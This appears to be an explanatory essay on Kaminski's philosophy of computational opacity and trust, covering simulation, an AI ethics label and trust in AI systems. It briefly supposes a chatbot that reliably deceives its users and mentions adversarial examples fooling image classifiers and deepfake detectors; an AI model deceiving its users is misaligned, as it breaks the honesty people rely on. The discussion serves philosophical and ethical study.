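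Resch and Kaminski made a similar argument in their 2019 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. They argued that computing technology makes scientific methods opaque, creates problems with reproducibility and alters forms of justification. The last of these follows from the other two, because scientists who can neither check every step nor count on getting the same result again need some other reason to believe what the computer produces.

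Formanek and the philosopher Juan Durán had offered such a reason in 2018. They argued that people can be justified in trusting an opaque simulation, much as they trust a thermometer, if the method behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually produces correct results. Scientists can gather evidence of reliability by testing the program on problems with known solutions, checking the record of similar simulations and consulting experts.

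This is only partly an objection to Kaminski. Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are opaque, and reliability is a good example of an altered form of justification. They counted Kaminski among the philosophers who had already suggested an answer of this kind, mostly without working it out. Their argument does count against a more pessimistic claim in the 2018 chapter, where Kaminski, Resch and Küster write that opacity calls the possibility of knowledge into question, insofar as knowledge requires justification by a process that is transparent to people. If reliability is enough, knowledge does not require such a process, and opacity is much less of a threat to it.

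Whether reliability is enough depends on the case. Weather forecasters find out every day how well they did, so they can build a record. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions of sea levels in 2100. Scientists can test a sea-level model against the past, but they must then assume that what worked there will work under new conditions. Hubig and Kaminski's pragmatic theory has the same difficulty, since it also relies on success.

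### Beisbart's definition

Claus Beisbart, a philosopher in Bern, objects to the concept of opacity that most participants in this debate take for granted. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) summarises the 2018 chapter as arguing that only mathematical opacity is exclusive to simulations, and agrees with it that the concept had remained unclear.

One problem is that Humphreys does not say which elements of a calculation are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the climate on a given date, there are few of them and scientists can know them. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but probably not all of them matter. Kaminski, Resch and Küster raise a similar criticism and soon withdraw it, for reasons Beisbart does not really understand.

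Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma by defining a simulation as opaque if people cannot check it by hand. Beisbart thinks this definition is too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has checked every relevant step of a simulation. She may still not understand how the steps fit together, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

Beisbart's own definition counts a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. He means scientists who have just built the simulation and run it for the first time. HadCM3, for instance, predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why fairly easily, by citing the starting conditions, the model's assumptions and the evidence that the program solves its equations well. To understand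 why, they would also have to be able to say how the figure would change under a different rule for clouds, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. They can find out by running the program again, but this takes a lot of computing time, and Beisbart does not think that rerunning it makes the simulation less opaque.

Beisbart's definition supports Kaminski on mathematical opacity. The ability scientists lack with HadCM3 is very close to the one Feynman described, which is to tell what an equation implies without solving it. The definition also applies to other methods, such as accelerator experiments in particle physics. This is consistent with Kaminski's position, because he never claimed that opacity in general is unique to simulation.

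Social opacity fits Beisbart's account less well. Beisbart says that the definition allows for several aspects of opacity, and suggests that they could correspond to the hardware, the computation and the model. The research team is not one of these levels. Beisbart also allows that a scientist can know an explanation because somebody else supplied it, so depending on colleagues need not prevent knowledge, though it may well prevent understanding. Kaminski needs to say when it is reasonable to rely on what colleagues say, which is a question for his theory of trust.

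### From simulation to machine learning

Resch and Kaminski's 2019 article covers machine learning as well as simulation. Scientists who simulate a flow usually start from equations they have chosen, even if they cannot foresee what follows from them. A neural network instead gets its parameters from training on examples, so there may be no rule that anybody wrote down. Resch and Kaminski cited research showing that image-recognition systems of 2017 and 2018 misclassified adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to cause such errors.

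Learning systems may not be opaque in a new way. In *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, Florian Boge and Paul Grünke ask whether any kind of opacity is unique to simulation or machine learning, or whether all of them continue older kinds. They focus on particle physics, where researchers use both methods. Beisbart left the question of whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation to future research.

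The philosopher Emily Sullivan doubts that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. She thinks people can't gain understanding from a network's predictions if they are unsure how the network is connected to scientific knowledge, especially empirical evidence. If she is right, scientists could follow every step inside a network and still not know what they can learn about the world from its success. Boge argues that Sullivan's view does not go far enough in an article for the 2025 issue of the yearbook that Kaminski co-edits.

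## What does Kaminski say about trust, and how has that work reached AI?

Kaminski completed his main work on trust, his Marburg habilitation thesis, during his Aachen period. His public profiles don't give the date of his Darmstadt appointment, but it probably came between July 2022, when a workshop programme on the University of Stuttgart's page *Viola Schiaffonati* still listed his affiliation as "Aachen/HLRS", and 2024, when he published as a member of TU Darmstadt. Formanek's takeover in Stuttgart suggests 2023. According to OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website, Kaminski is still a senior scientist at HLRS.

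### Trust as a riskless risk

A scientist who cannot judge a colleague's part of a climate model has to trust the colleague, and philosophers disagree about what trust involves. Kaminski described these disagreements in an essay for Hirsch, Bojanić and Radinković's *Vertrauen und Transparenz* (2013). Some theorists think people can trust only where they see a risk, while others think there is a naive trust that comes before any thought of risk. Some describe trust as a decision, others as something that grows unnoticed between friends. They also disagree about whether anyone could live without trust.

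The usual way to resolve a contradiction between claims about trust is to distinguish several kinds of trust and apply each claim to a different kind. Kaminski finds this too easy, because splitting the concept often enough removes any contradiction, and one might have learned something about trust from the contradiction.

He takes his main example from the philosopher Olli Lagerspetz. A host lets a friend stay overnight in a flat where valuables and kitchen knives are lying about. The host does not weigh the chance of a theft or an attack, and would find the idea ridiculous. If the host announced that he had ruled out a theft, the friend would be offended, because the remark implies that theft had been worth considering. Lagerspetz concludes that people who trust see no risk, and only an onlooker sees one.

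Kaminski accepts most of this but objects that it makes trust indistinguishable from ignorance. Someone who eats a genetically modified tomato without worrying trusts genetic engineering only if they know that the tomato is modified. A person who trusts must therefore be aware of a risk and exclude it at the same time. Kaminski calls this a "riskless risk" (*risikoloses Risiko*).

Kaminski had already said in his dissertation that trust brackets risk. In the essay he adds that this is a paradox, and he doubts that anyone can resolve it. One might say that the host knows the friend could in principle pick up a knife, and excludes only that he will. Kaminski replies that the host would probably insist that the friend is physically unable to do it. This reply is the weakest step in the essay, because people who say "she could never do that" are talking about character, and they know that her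 arm could lift the knife. A host can know this and still disregard it, much as a juror can remember a remark that the judge has told the jury to ignore.

The essay is more convincing against rational-choice theories, which treat trust as a kind of bet. In the sociologist James Coleman's version, a person trusts if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Here *p* is the probability that the other person will honour the trust, *G* is what the truster gains if they do, and *L* is what the truster loses if they don't. Kaminski follows the philosopher Bernd Lahno, who holds that such theories get the order wrong, since people expect a good outcome because they trust. In Kaminski's shorthand, trust turns a probability of 0.5 into 1.

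In Coleman's formula, the probability must be above 0.5 only if gain and loss are equal. If *G* is three times *L*, the threshold falls to 0.25. Kaminski presents the theory as always requiring a probability above 0.5, so his objection that people also trust at 0.5 or 0.4 does not refute it. His point about certainty still holds. A gambler who bets at good odds knows that the money may be lost and has no complaint against the roulette wheel if it is, whereas someone who trusts a friend feels sure of the friend and complains if let down.

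People usually have reasons for trusting someone, such as a good reputation or an enforceable contract. Kaminski thinks these reasons reduce the need for trust. For example, an online seller with a long record of satisfied customers is predictable, but the buyer may wonder whether the reviews are genuine, and then has to trust the reviews instead of the seller. Kaminski adds that such reasons often come from earlier trust, because nobody can earn a reputation until someone has trusted them without one.

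### How could I be so mistaken, and how could you deceive me?

Kaminski's 2023 article "Die Erfahrung gebrochenen Vertrauens" (The Experience of Broken Trust) is about two responses to broken trust. Someone who lends a friend 2,000 euros for a rent deposit, and later learns that the friend never meant to pay it back, is likely to ask both "How could I be so mistaken?" and "How could you deceive me?" According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the first response is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge and error, and the second is moral. Kaminski asks how both can belong to a single thing.

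The question is difficult because each response fits a different theory of trust. If trust is a judgement about what the friend will do, the lender has misjudged the evidence and should be more careful next time, but has no grounds to accuse the friend. If trust is a relationship in which the friend takes on an obligation, the accusation makes sense, but it is less clear why the lender should feel foolish. Most people in this position feel both foolish and wronged, and both feelings seem reasonable.

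The habilitation thesis, *Die verwickelte Einfachheit von Vertrauen – und ihre spekulative Struktur* (roughly, "The Entangled Simplicity of Trust, and Its Speculative Structure"), generalises the point. Kaminski writes in his PhilPeople summary that the different models of trust contradict one another, but that people must accept them at the same time. He makes the same claim about testimony. The word "speculative" probably alludes to Hegel, who used it for thinking that grasps opposites as a unity.

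The loan example suggests a way to answer the objection that two contradictory theories cannot both be true. On this reading, each model describes part of trust, and is wrong only when its defenders claim that it describes the whole. Unlike the strategy Kaminski rejects, this does not divide trust into kinds. The lender trusted the friend once, in one way, and both questions are about that trust. Kaminski would probably not accept so mild a reading, because it leaves no real contradiction to explain.

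### Why not make trust a matter of knowledge?

Trust seems out of place in science, because scientists ought to believe things on the evidence. In *Trust in Science. A Systematic-Historical Introduction* (2024), Kaminski asks whether talk of trust in science is a category mistake, or whether such trust exists but violates the norms of knowledge. He thinks an obvious solution to both worries, treating trust itself as a matter of knowledge, has problems of its own. Under that solution, trusting a laboratory would mean knowing that its results usually hold up, so it would not require belief without evidence.

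He sets out objections to such theories in "Trust in AI: A Unified Approach", a chapter of Bücker, Düwell and colleagues' *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance* (2026), which he co-edited. On the view he criticises, A trusts B if A has evidence that B will act to A's benefit. The evidence may be a record of kept promises, as David Hume thought, or a set of statistical indicators. Lenders, for example, can use an applicant's address, education and number of children to estimate whether the applicant will repay. Kaminski objects that A then relies on the evidence and the method of drawing conclusions from it, and hardly on B. On that view, a car that always starts would deserve trust in the same sense as a friend who always turns up.

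The theory also cannot explain why people feel wronged when someone breaks their trust. Kaminski uses the philosopher Paul Faulkner's distinction between expecting *that* something will happen and expecting it *of* someone. An astronomer may expect that a star will appear in a certain place, but if it does not, the star has not let anyone down.

The theory also allows trust to rest on the wrong kind of grounds. Someone who reads another person's diary, watches their every move and threatens them with severe penalties has excellent evidence of what that person will do, but hardly anyone would call this trust.

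These cases show that trust is more than a well-supported prediction, though evidence is still relevant. Kaminski allows that people form expectations about those they trust, based on the other person's free decision to be trustworthy. But a scientist who depends on a colleague's model of clouds has to judge whether that colleague is conscientious or careless, and a record of good work is the natural evidence to use. Kaminski's objections are more useful for understanding what colleagues owe one another than for deciding when to rely on them.

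### The Trust in Information project

From August 2020 Kaminski led a project at HLRS on trust in computing and digital media. According to HLRS, the Baden-Württemberg science ministry contributed about €550,000. Resch hoped the project would help scientists write more trustworthy algorithms, because he feared that growing scepticism could limit what computing contributes to solving global problems. A planned study of climate research would also examine the opposite danger, that people trust models uncritically.

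HLRS planned for the project to last three years, but it ran until June 2024, according to HLRS's *Trust in Information*. The six subprojects listed there dealt with engineering simulations, algorithms to support trust (for instance between scientists and policymakers), attacks on neural networks, medical decision systems, criminal investigations and urban planning. Climate research is not among them.

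The subproject on criminal investigations examined virtual reconstructions of crime scenes. The researchers wanted to know whom or what people trust when they accept findings based on witness reports or a virtual model. A model can be wrong, as a witness can, but it cannot lie. If Kaminski's objections are right, a court that accepts a reconstruction needs evidence that the software works, and it also has to trust the people who supplied the information.

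Another subproject concerned deepfake detectors, programs that look for AI-generated images and videos. Adversarial examples can fool these too, so the researchers analysed the defences and asked how realistic the assumed attacks are. Some attacks work only if the attacker knows the detector's internal workings, which an outsider may not.

HLRS lists a theory of trust for computer-intensive systems among the project's results and says the subprojects applied it, but gives no findings from them. The project also ran two summer schools and three SAS conferences: *Trust in Science* (2021), *Trust and Disinformation* (2022) and *Reliability or Trustworthiness?* (2023). The first two conferences led to the books of 2024 and 2026. One planned follow-up became Formanek's project on reproducibility. The other concerned modelling for policy, which Kaminski's OECD.AI profile lists among his research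 areas.

HLRS's *Building Trust in the Face of Disinformation* reports that speakers at the 2022 conference discussed media-literacy campaigns, browser plugins that rate trustworthiness, and algorithms that delete disinformation. They kept returning to the political question of who should have the authority to sort good information from bad, and found no easy answer. The philosopher David Coady cautioned that claims people dismiss as conspiracy theories sometimes turn out to be true, and he recommended judging such claims by their substance.

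That is good advice for people with enough time and knowledge. Kaminski, however, began the project by observing that people often lack the expertise to evaluate information and must rely on others. An official body could do the sorting for them, but they would then have to decide whether to trust that body, just as the buyer has to decide whether to trust the reviews.

### A label for AI ethics

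*From Principles to Practice*, a report by the AI Ethics Impact Group that came out on 2 April 2020, has 17 named authors, including Kaminski and Hubig. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology that also writes technical standards, led the group with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE headed the group.

More than a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI already existed, and most named similar values without explaining how to check them. In HLRS's *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaminski explained that the group chose a rating because it wanted something people could measure and enforce. He said countries would never agree on ethical rules to build into algorithms, and ethics boards inside companies could easily become a formality.

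Its method moves from an abstract value to things that an assessor can observe. For transparency, one of the report's examples runs as follows:

| Level | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Transparency |
| Criterion | Disclosure of the origin of data sets |
| Indicator | Is the data's origin documented? |
| Observables | From comprehensive logging of all training and operating data (best) to no documentation (worst) |

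Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, so people have to argue for each step. In the report's example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it all want good water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for drinking than for the fish.

The finished label would resemble the energy label on a refrigerator, with separate grades from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The grades describe the system, whatever its use. To assess a particular use, the group defined five classes based on how severe the possible harm is and how far the people affected depend on the decision. Uses in class 0 raise no ethical issues that need assessment, and in class 4 nobody should use an algorithmic decision system at all.

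A grade for justice depends on which indicators somebody chose, unlike an energy label, which relies on a physical measurement. The group acknowledges this and calls its examples work in progress. But a buyer who sees a B for justice must still trust the people who chose the indicators and those who answered the questions.

HLRS explains that reviewers using the scheme might ask whether a system could cause catastrophes or loss of life. That question concerns individual applications, not where AI as a whole is heading. No public statement by Kaminski on superintelligence or catastrophic risk from AI was found, and neither subject appears in his university or OECD.AI profile.

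Kaminski also lists working groups of VDE and of VDI, the Association of German Engineers, and a group on trusted information at the EU Observatory for ICT Standards. He does not describe his role in them.

### Who is able to judge an AI system?

Six years after the label, Kaminski, the Darmstadt philosopher Marcus Düwell and Philipp Richter published "Trust and Responsibility: Digital Systems from a Capacity-Based Perspective" in the 2026 volume. They cite the AI Ethics Impact Group as an example of the view that a system is trustworthy if it has properties such as justice and reliability. They object that this view assumes somebody can find out whether the system has those properties.

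When a bank uses machine learning to decide on loans, a rejected applicant needs to know which factors were decisive and be able to judge whether they were good reasons. The applicant still needs someone at the bank who can deal with an objection. Kaminski had raised a related question in July 2022, at a Stuttgart workshop he organised with the Milan philosopher Viola Schiaffonati. They asked whether epistemic opacity leads to ethical opacity, so that people who cannot understand a model cannot evaluate it morally either.

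In their 2026 chapter, Kaminski, Düwell and Richter separate the factual question of which people and organisations have the necessary capacities from the normative question of what would help them acquire these. They doubt that the capacities are widespread, but leave the factual question to sociological studies. They propose judging the conditions under which people evaluate technology as well as the technology itself.

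Bücker and colleagues argue in their introduction that more training in computer science would not be enough, because even developers cannot account for everything a learning system does. They compare the user to a driver, who needs less technical knowledge than a mechanic, and say that manufacturers should design cars so that ordinary driving skills are enough. Similarly, a medical program can leave a doctor able to make a responsible decision, or it can in effect make the decision itself. It would then be hard to hold the doctor accountable, and the patient would have reason to distrust the doctor's advice.

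The philosophical basis comes from Hubig, who argued that prudent people protect their ability to act. This requires *option values*, which preserve alternatives, and *legacy values*, which preserve a person's ability to remain the author of their own life. Customers may judge an industry-standard program overpriced and careless with data, for instance, but their judgement has little effect if they cannot switch. The 2020 report had already used both kinds of value to settle conflicts between other values, but the label used them only occasionally, and the newer work makes them central.

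The comparison with driving is limited because a driver soon notices bad brakes, whereas a rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell whether the bank treats a whole group unfairly. Detecting such unfairness takes data on thousands of applicants, which individuals cannot demand as a regulator can. The capacity to judge such a system may therefore have to lie mainly with organisations, as the approach allows, and individuals would again need grounds for trusting those organisations.

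### Can people trust the system itself?

Kaminski defended the idea of trusting technology in his dissertation, but in "Trust in AI" he calls the arguments that this is a category mistake compelling. The kind of trust people place in a friend requires someone who can freely make a commitment, and he assumes that technical systems cannot do so. Engineers call some systems autonomous, but they mean that developers did not directly determine the rules by which the system works, which has nothing to do with moral autonomy.

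Kaminski thinks reliability is not enough for trust in AI, though many people conclude that such trust can only mean reliability, as in Durán and Formanek's account of simulation. A chatbot that reliably deceives its users is not trustworthy, and neither is an accurate and fair system that fails to protect sensitive data.

He considers two ways to repair the account. One is to say that people rely on the system and trust its developers. Kaminski replies that the developers do not make the individual decisions, so people do trust the system to decide fairly. The other is to define a fair system as one that reliably produces fair decisions. Kaminski thinks this definition can hide serious violations. A lender's program might treat 999 applicants in 1,000 fairly and reject the last one because of skin colour. The program's high reliability would not justify that rejection to the applicant.

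Kaminski concludes that people can meaningfully trust technology without treating it as a person, and that this trust is more than prediction. On any such account, it is hard to explain who has wronged the applicant. If the program cannot wrong anyone, the blame must fall on the bank or the developers, and it is then tempting to say that the applicant trusted them rather than the program.

### Finding the right word

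Kaminski has also written about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a paper on searching for the right word, Kaminski argues that language and thought are neither identical nor separable, and that this points to a fundamental difference between human language and how large language models work. PhilPeople gives the paper's abstract, but not its title or date.

He starts from a familiar experience. Someone describing a mood may try "sad", reject it, try "disappointed", reject that too, and settle on "wistful". The speaker must have had something in mind to reject the first two words, so the thought was not identical with them. But it was not complete either, since the speaker grasped it clearly only on finding the third word.

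A language model produces text by calculating, from the words so far, how probable each possible continuation is. Current models can also write a draft, discard a word and replace it before giving an answer, so revision alone does not distinguish them from a person searching for the right word. A person rejects "sad" because it does not fit the mood. To defend Kaminski's contrast, one would have to show that a model has nothing comparable to test a word against.

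In the 2026 volume, Formanek and Sebastian Bücker make the related argument that language models cannot take part in what the philosopher Robert Brandom calls giving and asking for reasons. They conclude that doctors who use these models for medical decisions need to take specific precautions.
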